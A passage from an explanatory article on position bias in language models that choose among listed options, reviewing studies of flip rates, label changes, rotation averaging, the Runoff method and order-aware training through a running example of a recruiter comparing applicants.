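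Identical labels can affect results too. Results varied more when the researchers put an "X" rather than a dash before every option, perhaps because an X often marks a wrong answer.

Replacing labels with dashes and asking the model to copy out its choice suits short exam answers better than job applicants. A model can't sensibly copy out a whole CV, so the recruiter would have to ask for something shorter, most obviously a name, which brings back the stand-in names. Dashes also don't address the order of the applicants, since one still comes first.

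### Codes in place of letters

A study of image selection shows how much slot bias can remain without letter labels. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that reads images and text, to choose the best of three or four generated pictures for each of 300 requests. One request was for a family lunch in Chile, with children finishing a homemade corn pie. Seo presented each set of pictures in three rotations and used human ratings, which the model never saw, to measure how well each picture met the request.

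With the labels A to D, the model picked the first picture in 48.8% of 900 calls. A model with no preference for position would pick it in 27.8%, the average across 100 sets of three pictures and 200 sets of four. For the Chilean lunch, the model chose whichever picture came first, so its pick was rated 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 out of 1, depending only on the order.

Seo then replaced the letters with two-character codes unrelated to order, which made no real difference. The model picked the first picture in 51.8% of calls, and its choice changed with the order for 62.7% of requests, compared with 59.7% before. Seo also suspected the reply format, which asked for a full ranking and might have drawn attention to the first label. When the model only had to name its choice, it still picked the first picture 44.8% of the time.

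This model's choices depended on the pictures' positions and hardly at all on their letters, which is the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B, picked the first picture in 27.3% of calls, almost exactly the expected share, but its choices still changed with the order for 43% of requests.

Neutral codes are still worth using, because a code such as "7Q" is unlikely to suggest first place or a top grade. But a recruiter who replaces letters with codes without changing the order may keep most of the bias. Voting over the three rotations was more effective for Seo's small model, raising the average human rating of the returned picture from 0.770 to 0.795. A random choice would get 0.730 and a perfect one 0.929.

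### When the model writes the list

In a different task, removing the labels strengthened a preference for first place. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write four-option quiz questions and recorded where the models put the right answer. The odds that the right answer came first were 1.76 times as high without labels as with them. The increase was significant for nine of the ten models. DeepSeek-Reasoner put the right answer first in 28.5% of its questions with labels and 55.2% without.

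Putting more right answers first didn't always make a quiz less even. Gemini 3 Pro put only 13.4% of its right answers first with labels and 23.9% without them, which is close to the ideal 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception to the general trend, as its share in first place stayed at about 11%. Without labels, it put almost half of its right answers third.

These results concern a model that decides where to put the right answer in a quiz question it is writing. A judge instead chooses among candidates that somebody else has already put in order. Without letters to fill in, perhaps the quiz writer simply writes the right answer first and then invents the wrong ones. This can't happen when the list is already complete, so the quiz study gives no reason to expect that removing labels would make a judge favour the first applicant.

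## How can one tell whether slots still affect the result?

Averaging over orders, subtracting a blank reading and changing the labels can each leave some slot bias behind. The recruiter can check how much is left from the replies she already has, provided she recorded the order of the applicants in every request. Researchers mostly use four measures:

| Measure | How to compute it | What it can miss |
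|---|---|---|
| Slot share | How often the model picks each slot, over all requests | Opposite preferences on different questions, which cancel |
| Flip rate | Share of questions whose chosen candidate changes between orders | Which slots gain, and whether the order caused the change |
| Share decided by slot | Share of questions on which the model picks the same slot in every order | Flips that follow no single slot |
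| Accuracy by slot | How often the model is right when the correct option is first, second and so on | Switches from one wrong answer to another |

All four use real candidates, unlike the probe with identical options.

### Ten pairs and a perfect 50%

Suppose the recruiter shows a model ten pairs of applicants, X and Y, in both orders.

| Pairs | Choice when X is first | Choice when Y is first | Times the first slot won |
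|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | X | X | 2 of 4 |
| 3 and 4 | Y | Y | 2 of 4 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | X | Y | 6 of 6 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | Y | X | 0 of 6 |
| All ten | | | 10 of 20 |

The model changed its choice on six of the ten pairs when the order was swapped. On three of them it picked whoever came first, and on the other three whoever came second, so the first slot won exactly half the time, as it would with no slot bias.

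A pair with a steady winner always adds one win to each slot, so only the flipped pairs can make the slot shares uneven. Ok and colleagues showed that if every option appears equally often in every slot, the standard deviation of the slot shares exactly equals the flip rate times the standard deviation of the slot shares among the flipped questions. They call the second factor the positional skew. In the table, the flip rate is 0.6 and the skew is zero. If the first slot had won all six flipped pairs, the skew would be 0.5 and the first slot's overall share would be 0.8, or 0.3 above one half.

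Very different models can therefore have the same slot share. A first-slot share of 60% could come from a model that flips on 20% of pairs, always towards the first slot, or from one that flips on 80% of pairs with only a mild lean towards it. A recruiter would much prefer the first model because it flips on far fewer pairs.

Accuracy by slot has the same weakness. Ok and colleagues compared PriDe, which divides out a model's preference for each letter, with the method that combines each order with its reverse. Both reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across slots from 6.4 to 3.6 percentage points. But PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged, while combining the orders lowered it considerably.

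The flip rate depends on how many orders the recruiter tries. Khan and L took the questions on which Laya, the open decision model, was known to flip, and calculated how many a check with fewer orders would have caught. Two random orders caught 77% of the unstable questions with three options, 56% of those with five and 48% of those with twelve. Four orders caught 82% of those with twelve. The true figures are probably lower for long lists, since Khan and L had only six orders of the twelve options.

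### Moving the right answer

When the questions have correct answers, the researcher can put the correct answer in each slot in turn and compare the scores. Laya was right 77.1% of the time when the correct answer came first and 67.0% when it came last.

When the orders are random, easy questions may by chance have their right answers in one slot more often than in another. To correct for this in their twelve-option questions, Khan and L subtracted each question's average accuracy before comparing slots. They then shuffled the results within each question 2,000 times to see how large a difference between slots chance alone would produce.

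In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used accuracy by slot for a different purpose. The study tested whether models could answer 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges when shown only the options. Slot bias can look like success on such a test. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, clearly above the 25% expected from guessing, but it answered A on 92% of the questions, and the right answer was at A on 29% of them.

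Ovcharov took 400 questions and put the right answer in each of the four slots in turn, keeping the wrong answers in the same relative order. Suppose a model picks the first slot 10% of the time, the second 20%, the third 30% and the fourth 40%, regardless of the options' content. It will be right 10% of the time when the answer is first, 20% when it is second, and so on. Because the model has to pick one of the four slots, these accuracies add up to 100% however uneven its picks are. If they add up to anything else, the content affected the choice.

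| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 1.085 | 27.1% | 18.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 35.7% | 52.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 50.2% | 8.5 points |

Sonnet's total of 1.427 shows that it made some use of the options' content. But slots also affected it badly. It picked the last slot 45.0% of the time and the first only 7.7%, and its accuracy ranged from 12.2% when the answer was first to 65.0% when it was last. Nova Pro's average can't be distinguished from 25%, so its total is compatible with ignoring the content.

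The sum test thus detects an effect of content, and the gap between slots should be considered alongside it. A total of exactly 1 wouldn't prove that a model ignored the content. A model that picked the same option in every order, but was right on only a quarter of the questions, would score 25% in each of the four slots and also total 1.

### "AI-AI bias" and order

Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models prefer descriptions written by language models to those written by people. Five models each chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film, and every pair was shown in both orders. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-examined the public records of those experiments, which cover 75 combinations of writer, chooser and subject. For 27 of those combinations, the records include how often the chooser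 picked the first text.

Across those 27, the share of first-slot choices ranged from 0.109 (GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's film summaries) to 0.923 (Llama 3.1 70B judging Mixtral's product descriptions). The share of items decided by order ranged from 0.08 to 0.84, with a median of 0.40.

Because each pair was shown in both orders, the preference for a slot favoured neither writer, but it did pull the results towards a tie. Suppose a model decides 40% of pairs by slot and the rest by content, and picks the machine's text in 80% of the pairs it decides by content. The pairs decided by slot split evenly, so the machine's overall share is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. The main finding of Laurito and colleagues therefore still holds, and if anything their figures understate it.

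The pull towards a tie can mislead when its strength varies between choosers. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the machine's product descriptions, Llama decided 72% of the pairs by slot, against an average of 26% for the other choosers. Among the pairs decided by content, Llama picked its own text 1.9 points more often than the other choosers picked it. Across all pairs, Llama picked its own text 63% of the time, 19.5 points less often than the others picked it, which could be mistaken for a dislike of its own writing.

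Dropping the pairs decided by slot, as Żatuchin did for this check, makes the preference look stronger than it is in the full set. Close contests are the most likely to flip, so the pairs that remain are mostly lopsided.

The median of 0.40 should also be compared with chance. A model that chose at random would pick the same slot twice on half of its pairs, so the measure can't distinguish a slot preference from randomness. Random choice can't explain a first-slot share of 0.109 or 0.923, though it might explain a good part of the figures in the middle. In two runs on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other.

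### When the first slot deserves to win

A high first-slot share can also occur without position bias. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence and asked which dictionary meaning a word had in it. "Field", for example, has 17 candidate meanings, including enclosed farmland and a battlefield. The prompt listed the most common meaning first, and the models chose the first meaning about 58% of the time.

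The models chose the first meaning in 58% of the 4,861 questions, and it was the right one in 61.6%, so the high rate doesn't by itself show a strong slot bias, even with so many meanings to choose from. When the researchers put the meanings in a random order, the first was right in 25.2% of the questions, and the models' first-slot choices fell to about 23%. Average accuracy across five models fell by just 0.23 percentage points, and only Claude Opus 4.8 showed a clear loss, of 0.76 points.

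On individual questions, the models also picked the same meaning under both orders about 96% of the time. When the meaning they had chosen moved to another slot, they still chose it at least 93.8% of the time. The high first-slot share therefore mostly reflected the content of the options in that slot.

In an ordered list, the share of picks a slot gets should be compared with how often the right answer is in that slot. Equal shares should be expected only after the right answers have been balanced across slots. The recruiter has the same problem if her software puts the best-matching applicants on top, since a model that reads every file carefully should then often pick the top one.

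Philippov and colleagues tried one random order per question and did not repeat the original prompts. The order may explain some of the 4% of answers that changed, but others would probably have changed anyway.

### Eight orders against eight repeats

A researcher can separate the effect of order from ordinary variation by repeating the same prompt as often as she reorders it. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* with two versions of Jev, twelve open imitations and six ordinary language models. The main test had 1,700 questions with 4 to 32 options each. Of these, 1,200 were graduate-level questions from many subjects and 500 came from law exams. Every model answered each question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders, and answered the original version eight times in total.

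Jev 1.14 got about half the questions right in every order, and its accuracy differed by only 1.53 percentage points between its best and worst orders. Reversing the options gained it a net seven right answers but changed 409 answers, or 24%: 113 went from right to wrong, 120 from wrong to right, and 176 from one wrong option to another.

Song and colleagues then counted how many of the questions a model first got right it later got wrong at least once. Such a count can only grow as the requests add up, even for a model that varies at random, so the repeats are the baseline. Here are four of the models:

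| Model | Lost in eight identical requests | Lost in eight orders |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 (open imitation) | 0% | 23.2% |
| Jev 1.14 | 8.8% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1% | 48.0% |

GLM-5.3-Flash has the highest loss under reordering, but most of that loss also occurs when the prompt is unchanged. AutoTrust always gave the same answers to identical requests, but lost almost a quarter of its right answers when the options were reordered. Repeating the same prompt would not have revealed this problem. The other eleven imitations lost between 30.0% and 64.2% under reordering.

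The models initially answered different sets of questions correctly, and some questions were harder to keep getting right when the order changed. Song and colleagues therefore also compared the models on the 487 questions that both versions of Jev and all six language models had initially answered correctly. Jev 1.14 answered 84.4% of these correctly in every order, compared with 98.4% for GPT-6.1-sol. Three other language models also did clearly better than Jev, Qwen was about level with it, and GLM did worse. Jev, though built to choose from a list, therefore had no general advantage at ignoring the list's order.

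Eight orders were not enough to find every weak answer, since the eighth still produced the first mistake on eleven questions for Jev 1.13 and eight for Jev 1.14. Even when Jev gave the same answer in all eight orders, that answer was wrong more than a third of the time.

In this design, each option kept its label as it moved, so a preference for a label would look like a steady opinion. Six random orders also don't put every option in every slot equally often, so Ok and colleagues' formula doesn't apply to the results.

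### The paired exact test

Even a model with no preference for a slot will rarely split its flips evenly, so the recruiter may want to know whether an uneven split could be due to chance. PairwiseLLM, a software package for comparing pieces of writing in pairs, has a test for this. Mercer (2026) describes the test in the package's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* and reports a 2025 experiment in which models compared 20 short texts about grading essays. The models compared all 190 pairs in both orders, with five templates.

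The test uses only the pairs that flipped, and counts how many the first slot won both times and how many the second slot did. If neither slot has an overall advantage, each flip is equally likely to be of either kind, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that the same number of tosses would split at least as unevenly.

Mercer's archived results come from an older test, which *check positional bias*, an earlier help page for the package, also describes. It pools all the choices and treats each as a separate coin toss. The archive contains only summary rates, but if all 190 pairs produced two usable answers, the counts of flips follow from the rates. That makes it possible to compare the two tests:

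| Model and template | First slot won twice | Second slot won twice | p, older test | p, paired exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, template 1 | 30 | 1 | 0.003 | below 0.0001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, template 3 | 0 | 15 | 0.137 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1, template 5 | 14 | 15 | 0.959 | 1 |

The older test missed Haiku's bias, although every one of its 15 flips went to the second slot. The other 175 pairs had steady winners, so they gave each slot exactly 175 wins. The older test treats those 350 choices as tosses that could have come out unevenly, and they drown out the 30 that matter. (The paired p-values are somewhat too small as well, because each text appears in 19 pairs and the flips are not fully independent.)

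All five templates contained an instruction or reassurance about order. Template 1 included an instruction not to default to the first sample read, but 30 of DeepSeek-R1's 31 flips with that template went to the first sample.

With template 5, the same model has a p-value of 1 and a first-slot share of 49.7%, yet it changed its verdict on 29 of the 190 pairs, about 15%. Flips in opposite directions cancel, as in the table of ten pairs. The test checks only whether one slot gains more than the other, so it can't rule out that order decides many individual verdicts.

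A non-significant result can also come from too few flips. If a model flips on five pairs and the first slot wins all five, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 95% interval for the first slot's share of the flips then runs from 48% to 100%, which is compatible with both no lean and a total lean. PairwiseLLM's documentation warns against reading a large p-value as evidence that bias is absent. An interval makes this clearer than a p-value because it shows how large a bias the data still allow.

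### What to disclose

A recruiter who reports that her comparison was "randomised" has told her readers very little. They also need:

- the full template, the labels, and the exact orders with the number of requests for each;
- the flip rate over those orders, next to the rate for the same number of identical requests;
- the number of flips that went to each slot, with an interval for any lean;
- accuracy by slot, if the questions have right answers;
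- the number of missing or unusable replies in each order.

Ok and colleagues recommend reporting the flip rate and the skew together with accuracy, and both can be calculated without knowing the right answers.

Publishing the individual replies is better still. Żatuchin could examine slot choices in only 27 of 75 combinations because they were missing from the records for the other 48, and Mercer could not rerun the archived comparisons with the better test. A file with one line per request, giving the question, order, labels and raw reply, is small and lets anyone calculate all of these measures later.

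## Why do some slots stay favoured after every candidate has used them?

Counterbalancing doesn't change the model, so one that favours the first slot still favours it in every rotated prompt. The recruiter only ensures that every applicant gets that slot equally often.

A more serious problem is that the winner can still depend on the list's starting order, even after averaging over every rotation. AnyJev's results with twenty options showed this, and it couldn't happen under the additive model.

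Huang and colleagues measured how often reordering the options changes a model's answer as the list grows. They gave two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, the bank queries and newsgroup posts with 2 to 20 options, then shuffled the options once per question and counted the answers that changed.

| Options | Flip rate, one pass | Flip rate, rotations averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1% | 0.3% |
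| 4 | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 8.5% | 3.8% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 6.2% |
| 16 | 14.0% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 14.4% | 8.0% |

Averaging removed nearly all the flips between two options, but less than half of them with twenty. (With two options the averaged flip rate should be exactly zero, as it was for AnyJev's makers, so the last 0.3% must have some other cause, such as rounding in the computation.)

### Rotations are only some of the orders

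The six possible orders of three applicants form two sets of rotations. One contains ABC, BCA and CAB, and the other contains ACB, CBA and BAC. B comes directly after A only in the first set, and A comes directly after B only in the second, so neighbour effects can give the two sets different averages. The recruiter's starting order determines which set she runs.

Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, points out that K options have K! orders, which fall into (K − 1)! sets of K rotations each. Four options have six sets, and twenty have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Averaging over the rotations uses only one of these sets. A shuffle of twenty options will almost certainly produce an order from a different set.

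This only matters if the sets disagree, and on most questions they don't. To find the questions on which order makes a difference, Huang and colleagues showed each model the question with one option at a time and had it answer yes or no to whether that option was right. They then divided each option's odds of a yes by the total for all the options, which gives each option a share that order can't affect.

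With twenty options, the flip rate of Qwen3-8B's ordinary one-pass answers depended heavily on the leading option's share:

| Share of the leading option, judged alone | Answers changed by a shuffle |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | More than a third |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | About 17% |
| 0.999 and above | 7% |

The model's confidence in its one-pass answers was a much weaker warning sign, averaging about 93% on the least certain questions and 99.5% on the most certain. Uncertainty was also more common with more options. The leading option fell below 0.9 on 7% of questions with two options and 24% with twenty, which helps to explain why the flip rate rises with the length of the list.

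Ok and colleagues found a similar pattern across 41 models using only the ordinary list. When a question that flips is compared with one that doesn't, the one that flips has the smaller gap between its two leading options about 85% of the time. This is compatible with the high confidence Huang and colleagues saw, since 93% is still lower than 99.5%. A recruiter should therefore compare confidence figures with one another instead of trusting any figure above 90%.

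### Rearranging the losers

When an answer flips, it usually moves among the few options the model already rates highly. In over 90% of Qwen3-8B's flips, at least one of the two answers was among the three options with the highest shares. This could mean that only the positions of those three matter.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 600 questions with twenty options each. In one test they shuffled only the top three options among the slots those three already held. In another they shuffled only the other seventeen, so the top three kept their slots and letters.

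| What moved | Qwen3-8B, answers changed | Gemma 4 12B, answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The top three | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| The other seventeen | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| All twenty | 17.8% | 11.0% |

Rearranging options that had almost no chance of winning changed about as many answers as rearranging the favourites. A preference for certain slots or letters can't explain this, because the favourites kept their slots and letters when the unlikely options moved. The favourites' scores must have depended on how the unlikely options were arranged.

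Some slots probably stay favoured because a language model usually builds its representation of each word from the words before it, so the same applicant's record produces different internal numbers after a strong file than after a weak one. Rotation mostly leaves each record with the same neighbours, so it can't average out this effect.

Another approach is to stop the options from influencing one another inside the network. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested tree attention, which, like Laya's parallel layout, blocks attention between options and compares them only at the end. They trained a small decision model on about 890,000 examples. Switching tree attention on after training made the model's answers independent of order but lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Training with tree attention from the start caused no loss of accuracy on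 average. But a recruiter who rents a model through an API can't change its attention.

### Runoff

Huang and colleagues designed a method, Runoff, that needs no access to the network's internals. It drops the unlikely options before any comparison takes place:

1. Ask the model about each option alone, and turn the odds of a yes into shares.
2. Keep the leading options until they hold at least 99% of the total, with a minimum of three.
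3. Rank the shortlist by share.
4. Run every rotation of that ranking, and average the logarithms of the probabilities.
5. Divide the shortlist's combined share among its members according to that average.

Suppose five applicants get a yes with probabilities 0.90, 0.80, 0.50, 0.02 and 0.01. Their odds are 9, 4, 1, 0.020 and 0.010, so their shares are about 64%, 29%, 7%, 0.15% and 0.07%. The first three have 99.8% of the total and form the shortlist. If the rotations then give these three probabilities of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, the second applicant wins with a final probability of 0.998 × 0.55 ≈ 0.55, although the first did better when judged alone.

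The proof that the supplied order can't matter follows the same steps. Each request in step 1 contains only one option, so the order of the list doesn't change it. The shares come from dividing by a sum, which is the same in any order. The shortlist and its ranking depend only on the shares, and the rotations depend only on the ranking. Every order therefore leads to the same requests and result. The proof assumes that the model gives identical replies to identical requests and that no two options tie exactly.

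On the two open models and five benchmarks, Runoff's flip rate was zero, compared with 9.3% for averaging over rotations and 18.6% for one pass. Runoff also required less computation on long lists. With twenty options and a shortlist of four, the model processes 20 + 4 × 4 = 36 option texts, while rotating the full list takes 20 × 20 = 400. On the bank queries, Qwen3-8B took 77 milliseconds per question instead of 308.

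Some commercial services can return different probabilities for the same request, so a few flips remain. Jev's flip rate was 0.9% with Runoff and 2.2% with averaged rotations.

Slot bias can remain even when the flip rate is zero. Huang and colleagues also tried a version that ranks the shortlist and then shows it once, best first, without rotating. Its answers never changed with the supplied order either, but its accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 69.0% for full Runoff. The researchers think slot bias always helped the option that was already ahead. Similarly, if a recruiter sorted her files by surname and ran a single prompt, the verdicts would be stable but might always favour applicants near the start of the alphabet.

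Runoff also does worse than the rotation average on questions that take reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, it scored 1.5 points lower with Qwen3-8B and 3.1 points lower with Gemma. The problem is that the right answer can miss the shortlist in the first step, and rotation can't bring it back. A wrong answer to a physics problem, for example, can look fine until one sees it next to the right one. Raising the minimum shortlist size from three to five improved Qwen3-8B's score from 51.6% to 52.7%, but required more computing.

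The researchers also tested Runoff in an agent that operates a computer and must choose among an average of 110 on-screen items. With the larger of two models, the agent completed 27 of 316 tasks using Runoff and 21 using its usual single pass. With the smaller model, it completed 14 using Runoff and 9 using the single pass. They ran each version only once, so differences of five or six tasks could be partly luck.

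### Rotating again and again

Runoff relies on a single set of rotations because it rotates only one ranking. Zhang tries to spread the risk over several sets with IJev, which first ranks all the options by their separate scores and averages over the rotations of that ranking. It then ranks the options again by those averages and rotates the new list. After twenty rounds, it averages the results of all the rounds. The supplied order plays no part, so the flip rate is provably zero, though Zhang did not check this by rerunning the twenty rounds on shuffled lists.

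The extra rounds improved accuracy little. Averaged over five benchmarks, each of five small models scored between 0 and 1.8 points higher than with one ordinary rotation average, and the three Qwen models' gains on the bank queries were well within chance. The gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy did shrink in all 25 combinations of model and benchmark. However, a question with twenty options takes 400 passes over the list, and Qwen3-8B needed 12 seconds per bank query instead of 0.6.

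The rankings were still changing after twenty rounds, and IJev's correction for slot preference may be partly responsible. The correction averages the probability at each slot over the whole batch of questions and divides by that average. But every list is ordered from best to worst before it is rotated, so in each rotation the leading options of all the questions share a slot. That slot's average is high because of the options' content, and dividing by it pushes those options down.

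### A hundred and sixty candidates

On very long lists, the preference for early slots can become extreme. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models between 5 and 160 candidates, of which exactly one was right, and spread the right answers evenly over the list. One task was to choose a diagnosis from hospital records. With 160 candidates, the models' choices fell like this:

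| Model | First fifth of the list | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 13% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 69% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46% | 19% | 14% | 14% | 9% |

The models answered with a candidate's number, so they might simply have preferred low numbers. Lin and colleagues therefore gave the highest number to the first candidate and 1 to the last. The models still tended to choose candidates nearer the front.

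Accuracy fell as the lists grew. On the diagnosis task, Phi-4-mini dropped from 85.0% with 5 candidates to 9.0% with 160. Longer prompts explain little of this, because adding about 7,500 tokens of irrelevant text to a list of fixed length only lowered Phi-4-mini's score from 35% to 30%. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell much more slowly, from 98.5% with 5 candidates to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

To study how early candidates come to be favoured, Lin and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 79 wrong answers and recorded which one it favoured. They then inserted the right answer at different points in the list. The later it appeared, the more often the model kept its original favourite. Attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the text, didn't explain the pattern. Llama's attention was spread fairly evenly over the list and Phi-4-mini's was greater for later candidates, but both models mostly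 chose early ones.

Rotation would share out the early slots fairly, but 160 diagnosis prompts of about 18,600 tokens each come to three million tokens for one question. Lin and colleagues tried two cheaper methods on a 160-candidate search task:

- Shuffle the list several times, collect the winners and compare them in a final prompt. Llama's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 76.5%, with about six requests per question.
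- Split the list into small groups and send each group's winner to the next round. Accuracy rose to 71.0%, with 42 requests.

The size of the first gain is doubtful, because the shuffling method averaged 54.4% in a separate check with five random seeds and the same model, task and list length. That is no better than one pass.

Liu and colleagues report another steep decline on long lists. When an answer counted as right only if it was right in every order tested, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options but only 44.2% with 151. However, they tested as many orders as there were options. A model with an independent 0.5% chance of error in each order would get all 4 orders right 98% of the time, but all 151 right only 47% of the time. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a single reordering does more harm on a longer list. The flip rates in the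 first table of this section are better evidence for that claim, because they come from one shuffle at every length.

### Favourite grades

Sometimes a preference that survives randomisation is for a particular answer rather than a slot. In *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Jev read 6,400 pairs of texts and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or was neutral. Each answer was right about a third of the time, and the three options appeared in random order. Jev chose "neutral" in 38.8% of cases, and the rate stayed between 37.2% and 39.6% whichever slot the word was in.

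The effect is much larger on graded scales, such as ratings from very rude to very polite. Gao and colleagues measured it by the effective number of grades a model uses, which is e raised to the entropy of its choices. This number is 4 for a model that uses four grades equally often. It is 2.6, or 36% lower, for a model that chooses one grade 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time.

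They compared this number with the one for the correct grades, using six graded scales with 5,000 questions each. In the original order, Jev's effective number differed from the correct one by 35.0% on average, almost always because Jev used too few grades. With the grades in random order, the gap was still 29.7%. Across the nine models tested, the gap after randomising ranged from 26% to 46%. On three sets of unordered categories, such as the topic of a question, the gap was never above 1.4%.

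Order still affected individual answers on the graded scales. Jev chose the same grade under two random orders only 74.4% of the time, compared with 98.2% agreement for the unordered categories. Shuffling the grades can help the recruiter who asks for a grade from 1 to 10 deal with this effect, but not with a model's preference for a particular grade. If a model gives most applicants a 7, it will keep choosing 7 wherever that grade appears in the list.

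"Bias" may be too strong a word for some of this. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 40% every day, and must say "rain" or "dry", will say "dry" every day without being biased. A model that can't tell neighbouring grades apart may keep picking the one it rates slightly more probable. The data fit this explanation fairly well. On 36 graded scales, the average probabilities of Kev-4B, an open imitation of Jev, covered 94% of the scale by the same measure, while its final choices covered 65%. The graded questions were also much harder than the unordered ones, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If the recruiter's model returns probabilities, averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities, would keep information that is lost by taking only the most probable grade.

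Further training on 32,000 examples from eight scales reduced the gap for two sizes of Kev from about 53% to about 14% on new questions from those scales. On 28 other scales, the gap fell from 26.8% to 21.3% for the larger model but rose from 25.0% to 29.9% for the smaller one.

### Training a model to ignore the order

Training can also target slot preference directly. Maya-v1, Khan and L's copy of Laya trained on shuffled options, showed no detectable difference in accuracy between slots, but 10.7% of its answers still flipped when the options were reordered. Ordinary shuffled training rewards each right answer separately, so it adds no penalty for inconsistent answers to the same question.

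Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, added a reward for agreement among a model's answers. (This Zheng worked on neither of the 2023 studies.) GRPO is a training method in which a model answers the same prompt several times and learns from the answers that earn more than the average reward. PA-GRPO computes that average over several orders of the same question's options. With four options, it uses five orders and eight answers to each, so the average covers forty answers. An answer gains a point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong. It gains another point if it matches the most common choice among the forty, and loses one if it doesn't.

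The five orders are the four rotations of ABCD plus the reverse, DCBA, which the researchers added to break up fixed neighbours. The reverse only partly fixes this, since B immediately follows A in three orders but A immediately follows B in only one. Adding it also puts D first twice, while every other option is first once. A Williams square would have balanced both neighbours and first positions with four orders.

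Training made the models' verdicts much more consistent when the answer order changed. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same verdict in both orders 25.2% of the time before training and 88.0% after PA-GRPO. Ordinary GRPO, which used the same reordered questions but didn't reward agreement, reached 80.6%, so most of the improvement came from training on the task itself. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively better, the figures were 34.8% before training, 56.1% with ordinary GRPO and 58.3% with PA-GRPO.

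Zheng and colleagues then moved the letters and the answers separately, to see which still affected the trained Llama. These are the shares of pairs on which it chose the same answer both times, for JudgeBench and for PreferenceBench, a set of pairs with detailed grading criteria:

| What changed between the two prompts | JudgeBench | PreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| The letters only | 79.0% | 62.8% |
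| The order only, each answer keeping its letter | 45.5% | 66.9% |
| The order, with A always first | 58.3% | 87.2% |

On JudgeBench, the order mattered far more than the letters. Changing it alone reversed 54.5% of the verdicts, while a coin toss would reverse 50%, so even after training the model leaned towards a slot on these hard pairs. (The 58.3% needs some caution, because the accuracy reported with it, 57.1%, is higher than that level of agreement and the share of pairs judged correctly both times would allow.)

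PreferenceBench shows a different weakness. The model was consistent when A always came first, as in its training prompts, but much less consistent when either the letters or the answers moved on their own. Its training had taught it to handle one kind of swap. A recruiter who buys a model advertised as insensitive to order should test it with the labels and layout she will use.

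## When a choice flips with the order, is the model indifferent or mistaken?

Suppose a recruiter shows a model applicants X and Y in both orders, and it picks whoever comes first each time. Perhaps the model rates them equally and names the first because it has to name somebody. The recruiter can then hire either. Or perhaps it rates Y slightly higher, but its bias toward the first position outweighs that preference. If so, it picked the applicant it rates lower when X came first. Each applicant is chosen half the time in both cases, so counting choices can't distinguish them.

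The two explanations make different predictions. If the model is indifferent, it should show no lean towards X or Y when results are averaged over both orders, and a slight improvement to Y should make it pick Y in both. If the slot is overriding a preference, a lean should remain after averaging, and a small improvement to Y may not stop the flips.

### Three thousand dollars or a car

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that a model whose choice flips with the order is indifferent. They measured models' preferences among 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, by asking which of two outcomes a model would prefer. They presented the outcomes in both orders and usually ran each prompt ten times.

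They then fitted a model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, x wins 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, x wins half the time. Averaging the orders also puts a language model that always answers A at 50%, so the fit treats the two outcomes as equally good.

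When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders, so its choice flipped with the order. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. On pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o often leaned towards A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards B.

Averaging the results from both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices left out of the fit, across a wide range of language models. Mazeika and colleagues call this strong evidence that always picking one letter is a learned way to express indifference.

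### Would cancelling a bias look the same?

Averaging should improve the fit whether the model was indifferent or mistaken. The utility formula has no term for the slot, so a slot effect distorts the data, and averaging removes that distortion.

Here is an invented version of the car example, in which being listed first adds 2 to an option's log-odds and the preference for the money grows with the sum:

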